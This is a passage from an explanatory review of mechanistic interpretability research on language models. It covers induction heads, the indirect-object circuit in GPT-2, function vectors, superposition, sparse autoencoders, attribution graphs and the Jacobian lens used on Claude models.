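The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues counted them as important too. Each hidden state has only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions left very little of it. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training. Removing grammatical relations then erased the hidden states completely, and accuracy fell to 4.7 percent, the same as with random removal. By the researchers' own standard, that result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

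Amnesic probing was a causal test, unlike the earlier probing studies, but it covered only information that a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues presented it as an extension of probing rather than a replacement, because a probe must find a property before anyone can remove it.

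## Induction heads and the tracing of mechanisms, 2020 to 2026

Amnesic probing can show that BERT needs a property to predict words, but not how the network computes or uses that property. To answer such questions, researchers began to look for circuits, which are sets of connected network parts that carry out a particular computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text.

The search for circuits began with image networks. Barez and colleagues trace it to a 2020 article in the online journal *Distill*, in which Chris Olah and colleagues described neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah's group tried to work out the algorithms inside InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

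In December 2021, Olah and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach to transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Earlier studies of attention heads had mostly described attention patterns, while Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain the whole computation from input to output. To make this possible, they studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 attention layers and 96 feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues called the lack of feed-forward networks a major weakness, since these hold about two thirds of a normal transformer's parameters.

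### A running sum

Because every layer adds to the hidden state, the last hidden state is the word vector plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream. A final matrix U turns it into a score for each token, and multiplication distributes over a sum:

scores = U(x₀ + h₁ + h₂ + …) = Ux₀ + Uh₁ + Uh₂ + …

Here x₀ is the word vector, and each h is the output of one attention head. (The equation leaves out a step that rescales the sum.) Researchers can therefore calculate how much each head directly adds to the score of any token.

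The first term, Ux₀, depends only on the current word. It can represent facts such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A transformer with no layers has only this term, so at best it can reproduce the logarithms of how often each word follows another. The paper compares this to Levy and Goldberg's result that word2vec factorises a table of word statistics.

Heads also take their input from the running sum, so a head can use what any earlier head has added, even many layers before.

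Each head has two separate functions, which become clear when its matrices are multiplied together. If W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value, and W_O converts the result back to the length of the hidden state, then

qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ

output for position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues called the product W_QᵀW_K the query–key circuit, which determines the positions the head attends to, and W_O W_V the output–value circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

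In a model with one layer, each head can link the current token, an earlier token it attends to, and a possible next token. If "keep" appeared earlier in the text, for example, a head can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But the part of the head that sets its attention links "keep" only to "in" and "at", while the part that changes the prediction links "keep" only to "mind" and "bay". Because the two parts work separately, the head also makes "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models.

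Most attention heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. When such a head attends to a token, it makes the same token or a similar one more likely to come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied, by a measure based on the eigenvalues of the output–value circuit.

### How an induction head works

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head drew on each first-layer head. In the model they analysed most closely, most pairs had no significant connection. The exception was one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. Several second-layer heads used its output to form their keys, and the researchers named these second-layer heads induction heads.

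Suppose the text so far is A B C A. B followed the earlier A, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. Suppose also that each hidden state has three numbers for the current token and three for the one before it. A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1).

1. The previous-token head copies each token into the "previous token" part of the next position's hidden state. The hidden state for B now also records that A came before it.
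2. At the final A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, here (5, 0, 0). It forms its keys from the "previous token" parts, so it is in effect looking for a token that came after A.
3. It copies the token it finds there, which raises the score of B.

| Position | Current token | Previous token (key) | Dot product with query | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
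| 2 | B (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |

Without the first head, each key would contain only the token at its own position. The query for A would then match the two As, and the head would copy A instead of B. This is why ordinary transformers need at least two layers to form induction heads.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other does not help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The weights also supported the explanation, since in every induction head one circuit matched identical tokens and the other copied them. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to a special token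 at the start of the text, much as BERT's heads attend to the separator.

Attention maps show only part of this mechanism. In the example, the map shows a high weight on B but not the reason, which is that another head has already recorded A there. Elhage and colleagues saw this as relevant to the dispute over whether attention explains predictions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" looked for whatever simple algorithms small transformers contain, and the most notable one it found was induction. It explains how a trained network works, but not why training produces induction heads. The paper appeared over a year after GPT-3 and almost a year before ChatGPT.

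### An abrupt change in training

Three months later, many of the same researchers proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 had made this ability famous by learning tasks from a few examples, but Olsson and colleagues instead compared the average prediction penalty at the 500th token of a text with the penalty at the 50th, since a model that learns from the text should predict later tokens better.

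"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, some with feed-forward networks and some without, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Reading the mechanism from the weights was not feasible in the larger models, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and had to raise the score of the token it attended to.

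In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before this, the loss at the 500th token was lower than at the 50th by less than 0.15. Afterwards it was lower by about 0.4, which means the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model formed no induction heads, learned little from context and had no bump in its loss curve.

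The changes in individual predictions also fitted the induction-head explanation. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This timing is only a correlation. Other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might form in the same period, and some could also contribute to in-context learning. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for each small one.

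To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. Each key became a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own value of α, which is set during training. With this change, the one-layer model showed the abrupt improvement, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than before. This result supports the idea that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, at least in small models.

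The strongest evidence came from ablation, in which the researchers removed heads from the small models one at a time at many points in training, more than 50,000 times in all. In models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers did not ablate heads in the large models.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that met the definition of an induction head also helped with translation, attending to the word in an earlier English sentence that corresponded to the next French or German one. Another distinguished between types of made-up lines, such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When processing the colon, this head gave about 65 percent of its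 attention to earlier lines of the same type. The researchers suggested that such heads match similar meanings, while simpler ones match identical tokens.

They rated how well each line of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
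| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Heads with more abstract functions | – | – | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Weak | – | – |
| Similarity to small models | – | – | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong | Medium | Medium |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) rated the evidence that induction heads account for some in-context learning as strong for small models, with or without MLP layers, and medium for large ones. It also gave a medium rating to the evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large models. That evidence is mostly that induction heads form at about the same point in training as in-context learning sharply improves.

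The researchers were puzzled that, after the abrupt change, the difference in penalty between the two positions was nearly the same in all models, from those with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted every token better, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Because this measure gives small and large models nearly the same score, it is a doubtful guide to the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

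### A circuit for choosing between two names

In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and the University of California, Berkeley, traced a circuit in a complete language model, GPT-2 small. OpenAI had released the model in 2019, and it has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and a feed-forward network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it predicts the next word in a sentence about two people. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They chose this task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

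They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average difference in score was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

To find the heads involved, they worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with what that head computed for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement reached only a chosen destination, such as the final scores or the queries of a particular later head, while the heads in between kept their original outputs. If this shrank the gap between the two names' scores, that connection mattered.

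The resulting circuit has 26 heads. In the example sentence, its main parts work in this order:

1. When the model processes the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with the help of previous-token heads. Both kinds pass on the position of the first "John".
2. At the final word, "to", four further heads attend to the second "John" and collect this information. They change the queries of the heads in the next step so that those heads give "John" less weight.
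3. Three name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output.

To check the last step, Wang and colleagues calculated what the name-mover heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Here, the induction heads unexpectedly signalled that "John" was a repeat and where it had first occurred, rather than predicting that "went" would follow "John" again. A head's behaviour on repeated random tokens therefore does not fully determine its function in a sentence. The researchers did not work out how the heads produce this signal.

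Removing all three name-mover heads reduced the score gap by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these backup heads and suggested that they arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Michel and colleagues had found that most heads are dispensable one at a time, and backup heads are one way this can happen. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, which worked against the right answer.

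### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three standards.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit should perform the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The score gap fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87 percent of the original. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the original. Yet when the researchers removed the name-mover heads, the whole model still did well while the smaller circuit did not. A circuit can therefore match a model's performance and still lack parts that the model can use.

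*Completeness* means that the circuit and the model should remain similar when both lose the same parts. The full circuit passed this test for random sets and whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost as large as the original gap.

*Minimality* means that the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. For each part, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the score gap by at least 1 percent of the original.

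The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rejects names that occur twice, repeating the right name should make it err more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", the share was 0.4 percent. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

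These tests were causal and stricter than those in most earlier work on attention heads, but they covered only the heads. Removing any one feed-forward network after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not explain what those networks contribute. A first look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, suggested more complex behaviour.

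The task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong and reported 79.7 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names' scores, so their figure may not be directly comparable. The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test of whether an AI system can discover circuits by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer that describes the circuit's main types of head but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery.

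### Function vectors

Induction heads seemed a natural explanation for how models learn from examples in a prompt, since the examples form a repeated pattern. In 2023, two groups, led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd, independently proposed another mechanism. When a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", some heads appear to compute a function vector that represents the task, here "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the hidden states makes the model perform the task even without useful examples.

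In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the latter, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over normal prompts for the same task. If this raised the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the head scored 0.15.

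In seven of the models, none of the top 2 percent of induction heads were also among the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20 percent of a model's heads, choosing those with the highest induction scores but keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model,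 both kinds of heads mattered about equally.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in penalty between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now did more harm, reversing the earlier result, though the gap shrank in larger models. They concluded that the two studies conflicted mainly because they had measured different things under the same name. Earlier work had also used smaller models and had not separated the two kinds of head.

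The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, a set of open models with published training snapshots, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. They speculated that learning induction first helps models learn the more complex mechanism. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared.

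The boundary between induction heads and function-vector heads may not be sharp. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which contribute to tasks based on abstract relations. It compares them with ordinary induction heads and function-vector heads, and concludes that the outputs of symbolic induction heads can be regarded as function vectors.

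### Which parts of the original claim stand

The existence of induction heads is well established. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each gave 87 to 98 percent of its attention to the token that induction predicts, compared with about 1 percent for a random head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found heads with the same attention pattern in a model that processes both speech and text. Half of the 50 strongest heads for speech were also among the 50 strongest for text.

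There is also good evidence that induction heads help models copy and predict later tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from its models and measured how well they still completed repeated sequences. This did more harm than removing random heads, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did at least as much. In the smallest model, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward network. The heads are therefore one necessary part of a larger mechanism, as Olsson and colleagues had warned they might be in models with feed-forward networks.

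The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models has not held up for learning from examples. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three new models based on a 3-billion-parameter design: an ordinary transformer, one that grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying some of them, and one that used a block of layers twice. In all three, learning from examples suffered more from removing function-vector heads than from removing induction heads. Removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens.

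The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depended on how the model was built. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, for both kinds of in-context learning. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9 percent of the heads, losing induction heads did more harm as the text got longer. Late in the text, it did more harm than losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

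These results don't establish what happens in the largest models. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found that removing induction heads from a 66-billion-parameter model made it worse at learning from examples, but they did not control for function-vector heads. The studies that did control for them used models with at most 7 billion parameters, about half the size of the largest model Olsson and colleagues examined and a small fraction of the size of GPT-3.

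## Directions and sparse features in large language models, 2022 to 2026

Adding a function vector to a model's hidden states makes it perform a task, much as adding "woman" and subtracting "man" moves the word vector for "king" towards "queen". In both cases, researchers treat a meaning as a direction they can add or subtract. From 2022, they developed this idea into a general hypothesis about large language models and built new methods on it.

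### Meanings as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. A feature here is roughly a property of the input, such as gender or royalty. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the hidden state is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models store concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues cited word analogies among the evidence for it. They also argued that this was to be expected, because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and if a feature has a direction, a unit in the next layer can detect it with a single dot product. This argument is informal and is not derived from the statistics of text.

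Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they are the best description of only some. The success of linear probes is only descriptive evidence for the weak version, but causal tests support it too. In 2024, for example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction they could use to steer a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues add that the model may also represent refusal in other, unidentified ways.

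### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden state of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model may need to represent many more features. It could represent them if their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Suppose a network must store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

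- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding their directions. It reads them back by taking the dot product of the sum with each direction and then applying ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
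| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone and at half strength when it occurs with one other, but when all three occur together they cancel out. It therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If the three occur independently, two or more coincide in 0.7 percent of cases when each is present 5 percent of the time, and in 50 percent of cases when each is present half the time.

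Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

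Superposition would explain why single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Other researchers had already suggested it, and Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate it. Their theory of when it occurs is close to a derivation, but only for small networks trained on artificial data. They called it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

According to Barez and colleagues, superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Units that respond to unrelated things are weak evidence for it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when a network has enough units for every feature.

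### Vector arithmetic inside the model

With word2vec, people added and subtracted word vectors after training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reported in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* that language models sometimes do similar arithmetic themselves. The researchers gave models prompts with examples of a relation, such as Poland and Warsaw, followed by a new case, such as China. In a key step toward producing "Beijing", feed-forward networks typically added a vector to the hidden state.

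Merullo and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and found this mechanism for capital cities, changing words to upper case and forming the past tense. The finding covers only some relations, but it is a causal claim about how a model computes its answer, whereas the word2vec analogies described where vectors lie.

Word2vec-style arithmetic is less reliable on whole hidden states, which encode more than meaning. The hidden state for "boat" may also record that the word starts with "b", is in lower case and rhymes with "coat". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that the arithmetic works only in the part of the space that represents meaning. For questions about spelling, such as a word's first letter, the paper isolated the relevant information using induction heads that copy tokens. Arithmetic on that information was much more accurate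 than on the raw hidden states.

### Sparse autoencoders

If hidden states are sums of overlapping directions, researchers need a way to recover those directions without knowing in advance what they mean. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Its first half, the encoder, turns the hidden state h into a long list z of strengths, most of them zero:

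z = ReLU(Ah + b)

The second half multiplies each direction in the dictionary D by its strength and adds them up, giving Dz. Training adjusts A, b and D to reduce

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the hidden state. The second penalizes the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

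The three directions from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. The hidden state (1, 0) equals both A and 2A + B + C, so both reconstructions are exact. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. In the same example, reconstructing the hidden state as 0.95A adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.095, so the total falls to 0.0975. Later versions avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

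The method builds on older research in neuroscience and signal processing. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images into sparse components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. In 2023 and 2024, groups led by Bricken and by Cunningham applied the approach to small language models and found directions that were easier to interpret than single units.

By mid-2024, researchers had extended sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features, and Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-4's activations. Other groups published ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

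To interpret a direction, researchers collect the texts in which it is strongest and describe what those texts have in common. They have also tested some features causally, by strengthening or removing them and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues recommend causal tests because a feature can help to reconstruct hidden states without playing a meaningful part in the model's computation.

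### Problems with sparse autoencoders

In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary's features may almost never activate. More seriously, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features are more likely to recur than rare ones. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating the features as one workable decomposition of the hidden states rather than the true one.

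Features can also be unreliable detectors. A feature for words starting with "s" may stay off for "short" because a separate feature for "short" includes part of the first feature's direction. This lets the autoencoder use one fewer active feature. Researchers find such gaps by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same property.

Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for exploration. For a concept known in advance, they consider probes and other methods that learn from labelled examples more direct and possibly more reliable. They also report that autoencoders with better reconstruction at the same number of active features do not reliably perform better on practical tasks. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues published a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, but the ranking depends on which measure is used.

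### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how they affect one another. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace these effects for a single prompt. In a graph for "The opposite of small is", for example, features for "opposite" and "small" might both help activate a feature for "large".

They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the model's feed-forward networks, and its features replace them. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The researchers also fixed the attention weights at the values the original model had computed for the prompt. The remaining connections between features are then nearly linear, so they can calculate each one directly:

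contribution = strength of the first feature × its effect per unit on the second

If the first feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength raises the second feature's input by 0.3, the first feature contributes 0.6 to that input. Contributions from different features add up, so the graph shows how much each one matters.

The graph directly describes only the replacement model, not the original. When transcoders replaced all the feed-forward networks in an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt by adding a correction at each layer, but the features do not explain those corrections. To test causally whether a graph holds for the original model, they must change its features in that model and check whether the predicted effects occur.

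Fixing the attention weights also leaves out part of the mechanism. A graph could show that an induction head copied a token from an earlier position, but not why the head attended there. The method also requires a lot of computation. Training transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model took about 3,800 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Barez and colleagues list only a few later applications, including studies of how models compare numbers and how they represent several languages.

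### Circles and rotations

Some concepts do not lie along a single direction. Researchers have found that large language models represent the months in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues derived this shape for word vectors. Vector arithmetic can give the wrong answer when concepts are arranged in a circle.

When months are evenly spaced around a circle, moving forward one month is a rotation, which no fixed vector can represent. With January at (1, 0) and each later month 30 degrees further round, the step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5). Adding that step to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closest to June. The step from July to August is (0.13, −0.5), the exact opposite of the January step.

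Elhage and colleagues had already discussed multidimensional features in a 2022 appendix. According to Barez and colleagues, by 2026 there was substantial evidence of representations that directions describe poorly. Their examples include features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that rely on nonlinear steps. They call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

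One response is to look for operations instead of directions. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing a feed-forward network with a sparse mixture of matrices, each of which transforms the hidden state differently. For arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, one matrix can represent addition as a rotation. Such matrices may suit calculation better than a long list of features, but they are hard to interpret.

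### Hierarchies from word co-occurrence

Concepts also form hierarchies: an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Park and colleagues had proposed that language models represent each more specific concept by adding a direction at right angles to the general concept's direction. Changing "bird" to "fish" would then leave "animal" unaffected. They based this proposal on what a concept vector should do in a model. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026), Nava and Wyart derived a similar geometry from text statistics.

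They started from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in such hierarchies. Words that are closer in WordNet tend to occur together more often, compared with chance. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Nava and Wyart fitted the average co-occurrence of words that are d links apart, using the same measure M as Karkada and colleagues, with the curve

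f(d) = 1.967e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for words one link apart, such as "plant" and "tree", and 0.17 for words two links apart, such as "flower" and "tree".

As in the earlier theories, the word vectors follow the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, strongest first. One eigenvector is positive for "flower", negative for "tree" and zero for the other words. Its eigenvalue is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80

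The eigenvector that separates "bird" from "fish" has the same eigenvalue. The one that separates plant words from animal words has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.7, because words in the same branch reinforce each other. Word vectors with few dimensions therefore separate plants from animals, and finer distinctions require more dimensions. Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from broad branches to narrow ones, holds for perfect binary trees, in which every branch splits in two down to the same level. The proof assumes that co-occurrence is positive, depends only on distance in the tree and falls as that distance grows.

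They then compared the theory with word2vec-style vectors and with the final matrix of Gemma 2B, which turns hidden states into scores for tokens. In both, they found the predicted geometry across many small trees taken from WordNet. These comparisons are descriptive. The main result is the derivation, which suggests that a model can end up with this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. The theory assumes the link between hierarchy and co-occurrence, and the researchers excluded words that had more than one sense among those compared.

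### Concepts a model can put into words

Researchers can also use the final matrix to read hidden states. Multiplying a hidden state from a middle layer by this matrix, as if it came from the last layer, gives a list of likely tokens. This method, called the logit lens, dates from 2020 and works poorly in early layers, where hidden states have a different format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens.

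For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state h changes the final hidden state at the same position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The lens gives each token the score

U × norm(Jh)

where U is the final matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. A high score means that, on average across contexts, the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Each token also gets its own direction, which researchers can add, remove or exchange for another.

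Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, used this lens for causal tests on Claude models. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

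To check whether the "spider" direction already contained the answer "8", the researchers also exchanged the directions for the answers. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

In another experiment, the researchers built vectors for the hidden intermediate concepts without using the lens. They split each vector into a part made from at most 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they prevented the concept from re-entering the token directions in later layers.

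Not every use of a concept depends on these directions. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 responded as follows before and after the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
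| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the exchange changed nearly all the answers that involved naming the language or reasoning about it, and left the other two tasks largely unaffected. The researchers found a similar pattern with line length. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues had found a cell that tracked the length of the current line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed length, it broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, and changing them changed its answer but not where it broke its lines.

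The researchers also removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the strongest version of this ablation, its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues were looking for representations that a model can put into words, and were surprised that the model also used them for reasoning and for many different tasks. They compared this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. They took no position on subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache responded to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space*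 argues that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it may have missed something there. To test whether one concept could serve several tasks, the researchers exchanged directions. This gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The exchange worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The token directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states, so most of what the model represents lies outside them.

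Other researchers soon used the lens to compare models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports, as a descriptive finding, that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Barez and colleagues caution that evidence for shared representations usually depends on similarity measures, and that recent studies have found such results fragile.

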